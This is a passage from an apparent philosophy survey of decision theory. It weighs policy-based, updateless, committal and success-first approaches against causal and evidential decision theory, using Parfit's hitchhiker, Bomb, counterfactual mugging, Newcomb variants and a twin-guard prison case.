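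Barnett does a similar calculation for a blackmailer who has already copied the agent's source code but has not yet decided whether to strike. Paying would cost the agent $100 and refusing would cost $150. A causal agent treats the probability p of blackmail as fixed, so it expects to lose $150p if it binds itself to refuse and $100p if it stays free to pay. It therefore declines to bind itself, for the same reason it would pay once threatened. The argument that a causal agent would have wanted to be bound works only if binding would have had good effects.

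Even the hitchhiker can give the answer Dai gave for the woman with the bomb, that she did not in fact bind herself. To persuade her, one would have to show that her wish to bind herself still gives her a reason to keep to the policy after the wish has served its purpose.

### The value of reliable assurances

Barnett argues that a good decision theory should let people give assurances that others can trust. Under his proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, an agent chooses a policy by its effects, including its effects on anyone who uses it to predict what she will do. What she learns after the policy is fixed doesn't count against it. A hitchhiker in the desert who follows this theory can sincerely promise to pay the driver once she is home, because she will pay, and so the driver takes her. Nothing has to force her to keep the promise. When a critic asks why trustworthiness should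 be part of rational self-interest, Barnett replies that making the promise and keeping it is the sequence of choices that makes the hitchhiker's life go best.

This is a strong reply in the hitchhiker's case, because she needs the assurance and benefits from it. It is weaker in the Curious Benefactor, where she gives no one any assurance. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tries to extend the reply by arguing that before the toss you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that if you do, you had better pay when the time comes. Another reader answered that the odds are no longer even, since the coin has landed and the game won't be repeated.

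It is also unclear whether this is the right sort of person to be. A further comment describes "No-mega", a being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in Nesov's game. With Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the agent will meet Nesov's predictor and nothing if she will meet No-mega. A policy of refusing is worth nothing in the first case and $10,000 in the second. Paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about one third. People have plenty of evidence that others reward those who keep their word, but no comparable evidence about beings who reward those who would have paid after losing a toss.

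Barnett is candid about this. He thinks the agent should pay the $5, but says that he sees no compelling argument for paying in this case on its own. His case for it is indirect. The habit of setting aside certain observations saves the hitchhiker's life, so it is a good habit, and the same habit makes the agent pay the psychologist. (It does not make her easy to cheat. If the psychologist kept tossing until he got tails, Barnett says, that would be a different problem, and she would refuse.)

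The hitchhiker's case doesn't support such a broad habit, though. She would also get home with the narrower habit of keeping any assurance that has got her what she wanted. Someone with this narrower habit pays the driver and refuses the psychologist. Judged by the odds before the toss, she does worse than someone with Barnett's broader habit, but she and Barnett disagree about whether those odds are still relevant. The hitchhiker's survival therefore can't show that the broader habit is better.

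In Bomb, the woman has nobody left to assure, because the predictor is dead and no one else exists. She will not live to benefit from being predictable either.

The twins may have exchanged promises before the toss, which would have given each of them some security. But unlike the hitchhiker, who needed the driver's help, the twin who became the guard turned out not to need his brother's promise.

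Appealing to a benefit already received can also support implausible conclusions. In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Like the hitchhiker, he is alive because of a policy that now makes him worse off. But the driver was responding to the hitchhiker's own honesty, while the man's father was making his own decision. An argument from assurances applies only to the hitchhiker, which seems to count in its favour.

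### Was she merely unlucky?

Replying to MacAskill, Demski defends taking the left box in a different way. He judges the choice by the prior that defines the problem, as UDT does. By that standard, the woman who burns made no mistake, because the odds were a trillion trillion to one that her policy would do better than taking the right box. If she complains about the bomb, Demski says, she is like a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost despite enormous odds in his favor, and now calls the bet foolish.

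He adds that any decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations this process might produce. The story of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, which implies that the woman will almost certainly never see a bomb if she would take the left box.

MacAskill objects to using the prior as the standard. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found he prefers hummus. He says that judging by the prior would mean choosing avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies convincingly that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. The bomb case is different because the woman's response to the bomb affects how likely she is to see one, whereas taste doesn't affect which sandwiches are on offer.

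The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. A gambler bets before the dice fall and can't take her money back afterwards. The woman can still pay $100 and walk away, so she is more like a gambler who has seen the dice and may still withdraw her stake. That gambler would withdraw it, which wouldn't mean she had been wrong to bet. Demski can reply that a predictor who foresaw the withdrawal would never have offered her such good odds. That is true, and it explains why she should hope beforehand that she won't withdraw, but it doesn't give her a selfish reason to leave the stake on the table once she has seen the dice.

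Bomb is also the only one of these cases in which the loss is improbable. The agent who pays $5 had an even chance of losing the toss, and the guard had an even chance of becoming the guard. The hitchhiker's loss is almost certain, since she pays nearly every time her policy works. In all the cases, the policy's expected gains outweigh its expected losses before the outcome is known. The tiny probability of loss makes the policy in Bomb look less reckless from that earlier standpoint, but it does not help the woman who is looking at the bomb.

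### Whose fault is it if an agent cannot bind herself?

Defenders of CDT and EDT could accept that the hitchhiker dies in the desert, but blame her inability to bind herself rather than their theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view of another case in 2004. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham reads them as relying on what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against it. They never stated the principle explicitly, but one of them, speaking only for himself, confirmed the reading to Meacham.

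Their case is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Suppose that her choice about one piece neither affects her other choices nor gives her evidence about them. Taking one more piece never changes whether she takes infinitely many, so she should take every piece. She then eats the whole apple, worth 1, and loses 10. If she could have bound herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly all the apple and stayed in Eden. On their view, Eve is perfectly rational and does badly because she cannot bind herself.

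Meacham shows that this excuse would also affect other disputes, sometimes in ways that its proponents, who are causal decision theorists, wouldn't like. One of the main complaints against CDT is that its followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, and some of its defenders reply that EDT's followers end up poor elsewhere. If both boxes are transparent, for example, an evidential agent who sees the contents takes both, and so usually finds only the $1,000. If she could bind herself before looking, she would commit to taking one box, and would usually find the million. By the Binding Principle, her poverty therefore doesn't count against EDT. A causal agent doesn't have this excuse if the prediction was made before her birth, because she would then take both boxes even if she could bind herself.

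Arntzenius had a second case against EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A causal agent ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees every time, expecting to be $7 ahead after ten games. An evidential agent sees that, whether the prediction is a win or a loss, betting on the Red Sox leaves her $1 better off. She bets on them every time and expects to lose $7. An evidential agent who could bind herself before hearing the predictions would commit to the Yankees, so under the principle this case doesn't count against EDT either.

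The principle also helps CDT. Death has reliably predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and has written in his appointment book that they will meet there. The man is halfway between the two cities and follows CDT. As soon as he heads for one city, he has evidence that Death is waiting there, so the other looks better and he turns back. He wanders the desert for four extra hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go. So a defender of CDT who accepts the principle need not worry about the man's wandering.

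Meacham thinks the excuse is too easy. An agent who gains the power to bind herself has new options, so she faces a different problem. He compares this with giving the man in the desert a coin whose result Death can't predict. With the coin, the man would have an even chance of surviving, but that doesn't tell us what he should do without it. In the same way, saying that Eve would have been fine in some other situation doesn't defend a theory that leads her to disaster in this one.

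He does accept a weaker principle. If *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result doesn't count against any particular rule. But some rules do avoid these results. He constructs one, "committal decision theory", which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It gives each complete strategy S, covering every decision she might face, the value

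V(S) = Σ_w P₀(w : S) · u₀(w)

where P₀ and u₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities, and P₀(w : S) is the probability of world w on the supposition, causal or evidential, that she follows S. She then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She needs no special willpower and doesn't have to have made a plan. An Eve who followed this rule would stop in time, and a hitchhiker who followed it would pay and so would get her lift.

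A natural objection is that an agent should do what is reasonable by her present beliefs, not her initial ones. Meacham finds it hard to state this objection without begging the question. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objection assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means what committal decision theory recommends, she is already doing what is reasonable by her present beliefs. He thinks a decision rule is justified by giving intuitively correct answers, and his own has some drawbacks. Under his rule, an alcoholic should go to her favourite bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects that she will drink.

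If the hitchhiker's death counts against CDT and EDT, Bomb is a serious problem for committal decision theory too. The evidential version of Meacham's rule would have the woman take the left box and burn to death to save $100. Defenders of the rule could reply that her strategy would have served her well in nearly every other way the prediction might have gone. But Meacham did not let defenders of standard theory excuse Eve's expulsion by pointing to a situation she wasn't in. The two excuses differ, since the other outcomes in Bomb were possible results of the woman's own problem, while an Eve who can bind herself faces a new one. But that difference matters only to someone who already thinks the woman should give weight to outcomes she knows did not happen.

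## Is the best policy the same thing as the rational act?

In the desert, the hitchhiker has good reason to hope that she will pay the driver. Once she is home, she does better by keeping her money. These judgements conflict only if they are answers to the same question. Some philosophers think the first is about which policy or character it is best to have, and the second is about which act is rational now.

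### Judging acts and judging procedures

MacAskill takes this view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using chess as an example. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing may do more good by following simple rules, such as almost never lying, than by calculating each time. MacAskill calls the standard a criterion of rightness and the rules a decision procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness, but FDT's defenders mostly praise it as a decision procedure that makes its users better off, so he finds it odd that they present it as a rival to the other two.

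His own proposal, "Global CDT", is to judge everything by its expected effects, including acts, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but it may still be right to be a cooperator, for example if other people can recognize cooperators and treat them accordingly. When such a person cooperates, her act is irrational but her disposition is rational, which is consistent because the act and the disposition are judged separately.

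Cole Wyeth's *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* adds a third question, about which agent it would be best to build. The answer need not be anything intelligent. Wyeth suggests that it may be best to build a boat if the world is about to flood.

Procedures, like acts, can be judged ex post as well as ex ante, so these questions don't match up with the two standpoints. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that it depends on what the parent knows. Suppose the daughter faces Newcomb's problem and the predictor is long dead. A parent who can't see into the opaque box should hope she follows a theory that tells her to take one box, since that would be good news about what is inside. A parent who has already looked should hope she follows CDT and takes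 both, because she will then leave with an extra $1,000.

The same is true of the guard. If he asks after the toss which character would serve him best, the answer is a severe one, since he already knows he won't be the inmate. Elias Schmied makes a similar criticism of Global CDT in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). (LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on UDT appeared.) In counterfactual mugging, an agent who has seen tails knows the heads outcome isn't real, so she ignores it when evaluating characters as well as acts.

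Schmied suggests that people make a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. They would then act as FDT recommends without having to believe that every such act is rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study when to make one's future self choose irrationally. As with rewriting himself, making this commitment would lead the guard to be lenient only if he did it before the toss.

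### When it pays to be irrational

Schwarz treats it as standard lore that people are sometimes better off being irrational. For instance, a blackmailer would leave a man alone if she knew he was irrational enough to ruin them both rather than pay. So being known to be irrational can benefit him, but it doesn't follow that refusing to pay is rational.

A reader objected that only the man's reputation matters, so a rational man could just pretend. Schwarz agreed that the reputation helps, but thought people would also, in a sense, be better off if they really were irrational, because a good predictor would then very likely have put a million in the box.

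Schwarz also considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get as much utility as possible over its lifetime. He grants that in a world like ours, a purely selfish agent might do better with FDT. But the engineer can also choose what the agent wants, so Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people and has a vengeful streak. Such an agent would refuse blackmail without needing an unusual decision theory, because it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit.

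An agent can also take one box without making a new decision at the time. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that someone who has bound herself beforehand carries out her plan like an automaton. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a rational agent who knew about the prediction in advance would bind herself this way, but he denies that she could rationally decide to take one box once the boxes were in front of her.

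### Judging theories by how their users fare

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants a closer connection between rationality and success. He finds it odd that being rational should put anyone at a disadvantage among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He proposes testing decision theories much as researchers test medicines, but with imaginary experiments. On his proposal, the rational act is the one recommended by the theory whose users do best.

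Greene thinks that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they disagree about what an experiment should change. He uses James Joyce's version, in which a psychologist offers you $1,000, having already paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. If the experiment changes only your act and holds your bank balance fixed, accepting leaves you $1,000 richer. If it changes the decision theory you use and lets the psychologist predict accordingly, people whose theory tells them to refuse usually get the million, while the others usually get only the $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who cares only about causation can still favour refusing if she thinks the experiment should change the theory.

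Users of EDT also refuse the $1,000 and get rich, but Greene doesn't count this in EDT's favour, because their success doesn't generalise. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses, so her act is no longer evidence about it. Users of EDT therefore take both boxes and, like users of CDT, nearly always find only the $1,000.

EDT also has trouble with the Smoking Lesion, a counterpart of the case of the parasite and the kitten in which a medical condition, and not smoking itself, causes cancer and also makes people likely to smoke. A theory that advises against smoking costs its users some pleasure and protects nobody. (Some defenders of EDT deny that it gives this advice.)

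Greene holds three things fixed in his tests:

- The agents' beliefs are accurate, so that their probabilities match the real chances. A flu treatment hasn't failed if it does nothing for a patient who wrongly thinks he has flu.
- The agents have unlimited time and ability to calculate.
- Rewards depend on what agents do or would do, and never on which theory they use. If a demon killed everyone who used CDT, that would be no mark against CDT.

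Greene also rejects the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

His third condition rules out one of Schwarz's objections, that an engineer would be unwise to build an FDT agent for a world where someone punishes FDT users. It doesn't rule out Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If they do and the demon is right, those who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. The demon responds to what people would do, whatever theory they use, so the case seems to pass Greene's test.

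With perfect predictors, being disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem is therefore an advantage only if the probability of facing the original rather than the revenge is above a threshold just over one half. A commenter told Schwarz that the original is far more common in real life, because people are always judging one another's characters and deciding whom to trust. This is plausible, but Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and their reputations, so their choices may not closely resemble Newcomb's problem. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test. If so, a theory's success depends on which problems its users face and how often, just as a policy's value under UDT depends on the prior.

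### How an agent gets into a problem

Abram Demski argues in *Coherent Care* against keeping the two questions apart. Philosophers usually describe a decision by listing what the agent believes and wants at that moment and which acts are open to her. Demski calls this a decision-point. It may be all an adviser needs, but someone designing an agent also needs to know how the agent reached that point.

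Demski defines a decision procedure as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is a process, possibly involving chance, that takes a decision procedure, calls it at one or more decision-points, uses the acts it returns, and produces a world and a utility. The process cannot read the procedure's code. A good procedure gets a high average utility over a broad range of problems.

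Transparent Newcomb fits this definition well. With the usual amounts and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the process runs as follows:

1. Call the procedure at the decision-point where the agent sees a million in the large box, and record whether it leaves the $1,000 behind.
2. With probability 0.99, fill the large box if the procedure left the $1,000, and keep the box empty if it didn't. With probability 0.01, do the opposite.
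3. Show the agent the real boxes, call the procedure again, and let her keep what it takes.

A procedure that leaves the $1,000 when the large box is full and takes it when the large box is empty earns an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A procedure that always takes both boxes earns an average of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. Yet when the large box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 yields $1,000,000. An agent following CDT or EDT compares only these two payoffs, while an agent following UDT compares the averages.

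A test is unfair if it gives the agent false information, so Demski asks for calibration, meaning that the agent's probabilities match those of the process when the agent's own procedure is the one used in it. The Smoking Lesion does not meet this requirement for CDT. Suppose half of the population has the lesion, and the agent believes that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have it. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, so only 50% of smokers have the lesion, and the belief that was supposed to make the problem difficult is false.

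One of Demski's two ways to make calibration precise is *observation calibration*. Each call gives the procedure an observation, and the agent's probabilities must match the true probabilities given that observation. The condition allows hypothetical observations, so Transparent Newcomb satisfies it even though the predictor may ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box when the box will turn out to be empty.

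Under *subjective-state calibration*, any beliefs the process gives the procedure must match how things stand in the runs where it gives them. Transparent Newcomb as described above fails this condition, because in step 1 the agent is certain that the box is full when it may end up empty. We can fix this by having the process tell her only that the box *appears* full. She must then allow that she may be in the predictor's test. If both calls count equally and she is someone who leaves the $1,000, about half of the calls in which the box appears full are tests. Her choice in a test affects whether the real box gets the million. If she cares about what the real agent receives, even a causal agent now leaves the $1,000, since this gains about $490,000 in expectation and costs about $500.

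Observation calibration therefore favours UDT, while under subjective-state calibration an agent who updates has the information she needs to choose well. Demski finds observation calibration more general, though he could imagine concluding that the two are equally general. He admits that subjective-state calibration requires a view about how to count the calls, which is disputed.

David Lewis would have objected to requiring calibration, because he thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that this is a reasonable aim for an adviser, but that a designer would not introduce such a flaw on purpose. He agrees that calibration isn't always realistic, because agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances.

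The argument about design doesn't refute the view that the best policy and the rational act are separate questions. MacAskill can agree that the procedure worth $990,010 is better to have and still say that an agent who sees a full box should take the extra $1,000. Schwarz prefers a test that compares theories across many decisions, regardless of how the agents came to face them. On that test, taking both boxes wins by $1,000 whether the large box is full or empty. He concedes that he can't prove his test is better.

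Demski also argues from what an agent is. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose and don't normally conflict. An evidential agent who would pay to bind herself before looking into the boxes is in conflict with her later self. If avoiding such conflicts is part of being an agent, a theory that judges each act separately leaves out something important.

But this principle is less demanding than UDT. It requires the parts of an agent to care about the same thing, though they may hold different beliefs about it. Demski even lets an agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, on the grounds that she wants utility in the real world and was unsure which world that was. When she learns how the coin landed, she learns what to care about. In his scheme, an agent who always updates treats every fact as information about what to care about, and a fully updateless agent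 treats no fact that way. He calls this picture speculative and says he hasn't worked out all the details.

### Are the twins one agent or two?

Tom and Tim, the twins in the prison case, might be one agent at two decision-points or two agents with a conflict of interest. Demski's definition doesn't settle which. To write the case as a decision problem, one has to say who gets the procedure and whose losses count. These are the average results:

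| Who gets the procedure | Whose losses count | Lenient | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both twins | Both twins' | −10 | −100 |
| Both twins | Tom's | −5 | −50 |
| Tom only, with Tim severe | Tom's | −55 | −50 |
| Tom only, with Tim lenient | Tom's | −5 | 0 |

Greene's method requires a similar decision about whether to give a theory to both twins or only one. A theory that recommends leniency does well if both twins have it and badly if only one does.

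In the top row, the twins are one agent with a single purpose. A severe guard saves 10 in one part of the agent and loses 100 in another, which is the kind of conflict Demski's principle forbids. Even a guard who knows his role and how the coin landed compares −10 with −100, because the inmate is a real person in the same prison.

In the bottom two rows, the twins are two agents. Tom's procedure controls only Tom, and leniency leaves him 5 worse off on average whatever Tim does. If Tom is severe and Tim suffers, one agent has harmed another, which may be cruel, but neither is working against himself.

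The second row gives the figures that an evidential twin compares before the toss. Tom wanted leniency then, but he will want severity if he becomes the guard. Despite this apparent conflict, he is in the same position as the agent in counterfactual mugging, whom Demski allows to keep her money because she cares about the real world. Tom can give the same reason for being severe, so the principle permits severity even if it doesn't require it.

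Demski's principle thus supports leniency only if the twins are one agent. On Demski's view, parts form one agent because they care about the same thing, but in the prison case, by stipulation, each twin cares only about his own losses. Sharing a decision procedure isn't enough to make them one agent, since two copies of a chess program can play each other and each will try to win. Twins who cared equally about each other's losses would meet Demski's condition, but then a guard who knew his role and followed ordinary CDT would be lenient too.

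## Which facts should be treated as known before the choice?

The guard is lenient if he sets q, his probability of being the guard, at 0.5, and severe if he sets it at 1. To get 0.5, he has to ignore the result of the toss. But he also knows that the coin was fair, that leniency leaves him 10 worse off, and that his brother uses the same decision procedure. If he ignored these facts too, he would have nothing left to calculate with. Anyone who wants to judge choices ex ante therefore needs a rule for which facts the chooser should ignore behind the veil of ignorance and which he should treat as known.

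The chooser could ignore all his evidence, or only what happened after his policy took shape. He could also keep his present beliefs and imagine choosing at an earlier time, or ignore only what he learned after a real chance to commit himself. All of these approaches lead the hitchhiker to pay the driver in the usual version of Parfit's hitchhiker, but they lead to different choices in the case with the guard.

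### Ignoring all evidence

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and Meacham's committal decision theory both rank policies using a prior that leaves out everything the agent has learned. In Meacham's theory, this prior is the agent's initial credences, or degrees of belief. This approach is attractive because nobody has to justify ignoring one piece of evidence while keeping another.

The main difficulty is where the prior comes from. Meacham suggests three possibilities:

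- the first credences the agent actually had
- her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence whatsoever
- the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation

An agent's first credences may be foolish. Suppose that Tom, as a small child, was convinced he was lucky and would have given himself a 0.95 chance of becoming the guard. By those credences, leniency is worth −9.5 and severity −5. If the adult Tom has to judge by them, he should be severe, even though he has since learned that coins don't favour him.

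Ur-priors exclude childish mistakes. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. If they differ, two guards with the same evidence and payoffs might rightly make opposite choices because of credences that neither has ever held. The ideal subject favours severity if the agent's "situation" includes the guard's role and leniency if it doesn't. Someone therefore has to decide which facts belong to the situation, but the prior was supposed to settle that.

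Meacham also gives a version that, like standard decision theory, uses only the agent's present credences and utilities. She averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been:

V\*(S) = Σᵢ P(pᵢ) · Σ_w pᵢ(w : S) · u(w)

Each pᵢ is a candidate for her initial credences, P(pᵢ) is her present probability that pᵢ is correct, and u is her present utility function. A guard who thinks it equally likely that he started out with q at 0.5 or at 0.95 would use the average, 0.725. Leniency is then worth −7.25 and severity −27.5. Averaging helps an agent who is unsure what her initial credences were, but it doesn't settle which credences count as initial.

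The prior is less of a problem for the guard than all this suggests. Let t be the prior probability of the whole story, including the twins, the prison and the fair coin. The story contributes −5t to the value of leniency and −50t to the value of severity, so leniency is better however small t is. This requires only that the two results of the toss have equal prior probability within the story, as they should if the coin is fair. The rest of the prior matters only if the guard's policy has consequences in some other story, for example if he might meet a being who rewards severe guards.

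Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, also objects to ur-priors because an agent with no evidence doesn't know what time it is. This matters because he thinks agents should evaluate their plans by their effects. Suppose the driver predicts on 1 July 2013 whether the hitchhiker will pay. A strategy of paying can cause her rescue only if she adopts it before that date. If survival is worth 1,000,000, the reward costs 1,000 and the driver is almost never wrong, paying is the better strategy when her probability that it is before that date is above 0.001. If the reward costs 500,000, the threshold is 0.5. So whether she should pay would depend on where 1 July 2013 falls among all the dates it might have been for her, which seems irrelevant. In his later paper, Greene says that such credences seem vague or impossible to specify.

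The same difficulty affects a causal guard if he and his twin are copies of one original. Let a be his ur-prior probability of being located before the copying. Before the copying, his policy will govern both twins, so leniency is better by 45. Afterwards it governs only him, so leniency leaves him 5 worse off on average. Leniency is therefore the better strategy if 45a is more than 5(1 − a), which means a is above 0.1. There seems to be no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.02 as the value of a. An evidential guard doesn't need a value for a, because his policy is equally good evidence of his twin's before and after the copying.

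### Reasoning from an earlier time

Greene concludes that Meacham was wrong to take away the agent's information. A causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already responded to her choice by the time she makes it, and having less information does not change that. She needs to evaluate her plans from a time when they could still have affected the predictor's response. Under Greene's rule, inceptive maximization, an agent should follow the plan that would have had the greatest expected utility "at the beginning".

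She may use what she now knows about the situation to work out what that plan is. If the hitchhiker discovers after her rescue that the driver was only guessing, she may keep her money, because planning to pay would not have improved her chances of rescue.

One might think that any time before the prediction would do. Greene shows otherwise by adding a second psychologist to Newcomb's problem. As usual, someone offers the agent $1,000, having already given her $1,000,000 if he predicted that she would refuse it. But earlier still, a kinder psychologist gave her $1,000,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would *accept* the $1,000. Each is right 90% of the time. The plans are worth:

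| Standpoint | Plan to accept | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 |
| Between the predictions, leaving out the billion | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| After both, leaving out both prizes | $1,000 | $0 |

An agent told to follow whatever plan was best at *some* earlier time would get contradictory instructions. If the agent instead follows the plan that was best at the earliest possible time, it takes both predictions into account and accepts.

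Greene considers going back to the beginning of the agent's life or to the beginning of everything. In 2013 he leaned towards the beginning of everything, since it would be arbitrary to treat a prediction made moments before the agent's birth differently from one made moments after. By 2018 he had drawn a line much like the one he had called arbitrary, and his tests of decision theories now start when an agent can adopt a theory. He says that if the prediction came before the agent's birth, a test would measure the merits of whatever produced her, not the rationality of her decisions.

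The distinction between an earlier time and a more ignorant standpoint is a good one, and the hitchhiker needs the earlier time while the guard needs the ignorance. Suppose that a causal hitchhiker wakes in a dark car, unsure whether the driver has brought her home or left her in the desert. Her ignorance gives her no reason to pay, since nothing she decides now can affect what he did. Now suppose that a week before the toss, an infallible forecaster tells Tom that he will be the guard. Tom will favour severity even at that early time, because he knows his role. If instead the toss has taken place and the result is in a sealed envelope, an evidential Tom will still favour leniency, so the date of the toss is irrelevant.

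Greene doesn't say whether an agent who reasons from the beginning should still treat the result of a coin toss as known. The agent keeps what she has learned about the driver's reliability, but she can't treat the rescue as known, or her plan would seem to make no difference to it. One rule would be to set aside only the facts that the agent's plan could have affected. The guard's plan could not have affected the coin, so he would still treat himself as the guard and be severe. If he instead imagines having only the information available at the earlier time, he must set aside the result of the toss too. But then he has changed his information as well as his place in time, and he needs to know what an agent at the beginning of everything would have believed, which comes close to requiring the ur-priors that Greene wanted to avoid.

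### Ignoring whatever happened after the policy took shape

Barnett ties the veil to a particular physical event. In his policy-based causal decision theory, an agent chooses among policies by their effects, so he has to say when and where her policy is located. He draws each decision problem as a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent compares acts by varying the point in the diagram that represents her act and holding everything before it fixed. Barnett's agent does the same one step earlier, at the policy node, which stands for the earliest physical system that faithfully implements her decision procedure.

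For a machine, this is its original source code. The code could be a computer file or notes on a napkin, as long as a causal chain leads from it to the machine. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

The word "earliest" matters when a blackmailer has already copied the agent's source code. A causal agent in this case declines to bind herself to refuse, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that an agent who chose policies by their effects would decline too. Barnett replies that they have put her policy in the wrong place. If she evaluates policies from the original code, which produced both her and the copy, a policy of refusing prevents the blackmail.

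He also argues against going back further. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state determines every policy anyone will ever have, and an agent who treated that state as her policy would be pretending to control the history of the world. The initial state doesn't implement her procedure, so it isn't the node. The programmer who wrote her code isn't the node, because she has no control over him either.

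Two stories show how much depends on this definition. In the first, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build a machine that runs it. In the second, the professor writes only an instruction for each student to design an agent that uses their favourite decision theory. The students work separately and happen to build machines that run the same algorithm. Barnett stipulates that the students never make mistakes.

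If the professor writes the algorithm on the board, that writing is the policy node for both machines. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, each machine then treats its policy as a cause of what both will do, so they cooperate. If the professor leaves the choice of algorithm to the students, each student's design is a separate node. The machines are just as similar, but neither machine's policy affects the other's, so they defect. Barnett concludes that the usual description of the twin prisoner's dilemma is incomplete because it leaves out how the twins came to be alike.

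By this standard, human twins resemble the machines that the students designed separately. Identical twins come from one embryo, but they grow their neurons after it has split. Like the professor's instruction, the embryo doesn't contain a decision procedure. Tom's policy and Tim's are then separate nodes with a common cause. Before the toss, leniency would lower Tom's expected payoff by 5 and wouldn't make Tim lenient. So under Barnett's theory, Tom should be severe even behind the veil, unless the twins are artificial agents built from one design.

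Barnett uses the time of the policy to determine which facts the agent should ignore. In the Curious Benefactor, where a psychologist asks for $5 after a coin lands tails, the policy comes before the toss and the act comes after. When the agent works out the effects of her policy, she could treat the coin as tails, because she has seen it, or as random. Without a rule for this, Barnett's theory would not settle what she should do. His rule is to treat everything between the policy and the act as random, with the probabilities it had in advance, even when she knows how it turned out. She therefore pays the $5. What she has seen still determines which part of her policy she carries out.

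Barnett uses a case suggested by the philosopher Hilary Greaves to argue that an agent who ignores later events in this way need not assume that she has always acted well. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year she could have filled in a form that would give her $100 off. Doing so was clearly rational, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her probability of having filled it in, joining is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least 0.5. Barnett's agent makes the same calculation, because the policies she compares differ only in whether she joins now, and neither includes filling in the form last year.

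It can be hard to separate a policy from the influences on it. If the cancer-causing lesion in the Smoking Lesion were part of the physical system that makes up the smoker's policy, she would seem to have control over whether she gets cancer, and would refrain from smoking for no good reason. Barnett thinks the lesion should count only as an influence, but he admits that the general line between policies and influences looks "worryingly arbitrary".

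Barnett also leaves unclear how to treat an old event that the agent has only just learned about. Suppose someone tossed the coin before the procedure existed, and the guard hears the result today. The toss came before his policy, but the message that he is the guard came after it. If the guard ignores the message, he still treats the coin as random and is lenient. If he treats every event before his policy as known, he knows his role and is severe. Barnett doesn't have to choose between these, because in his own examples the event and the news of it both come after the policy.

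### Ignoring only what came after a real chance to commit

A CDT agent who can modify himself offers a less demanding standard. He rewrites himself as soon as that would have good effects, and from then on follows the policy he chose. He ignores only the facts he learned after the change. He Actually occupied the standpoint from which he judges, unlike an agent who judges as if he had no evidence or stood at the beginning of everything. Even a critic who thinks that only the actual situation matters can accept that the agent had good reason to make the change when he made it.

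Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of "resolute choice" is similar but requires no rewriting. An agent who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and later does. Greene objects that an agent with no warning has no chance to make such a resolution beforehand. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after the psychologist has made it, so McClennen's theory has her take the extra $1,000 and she does badly.

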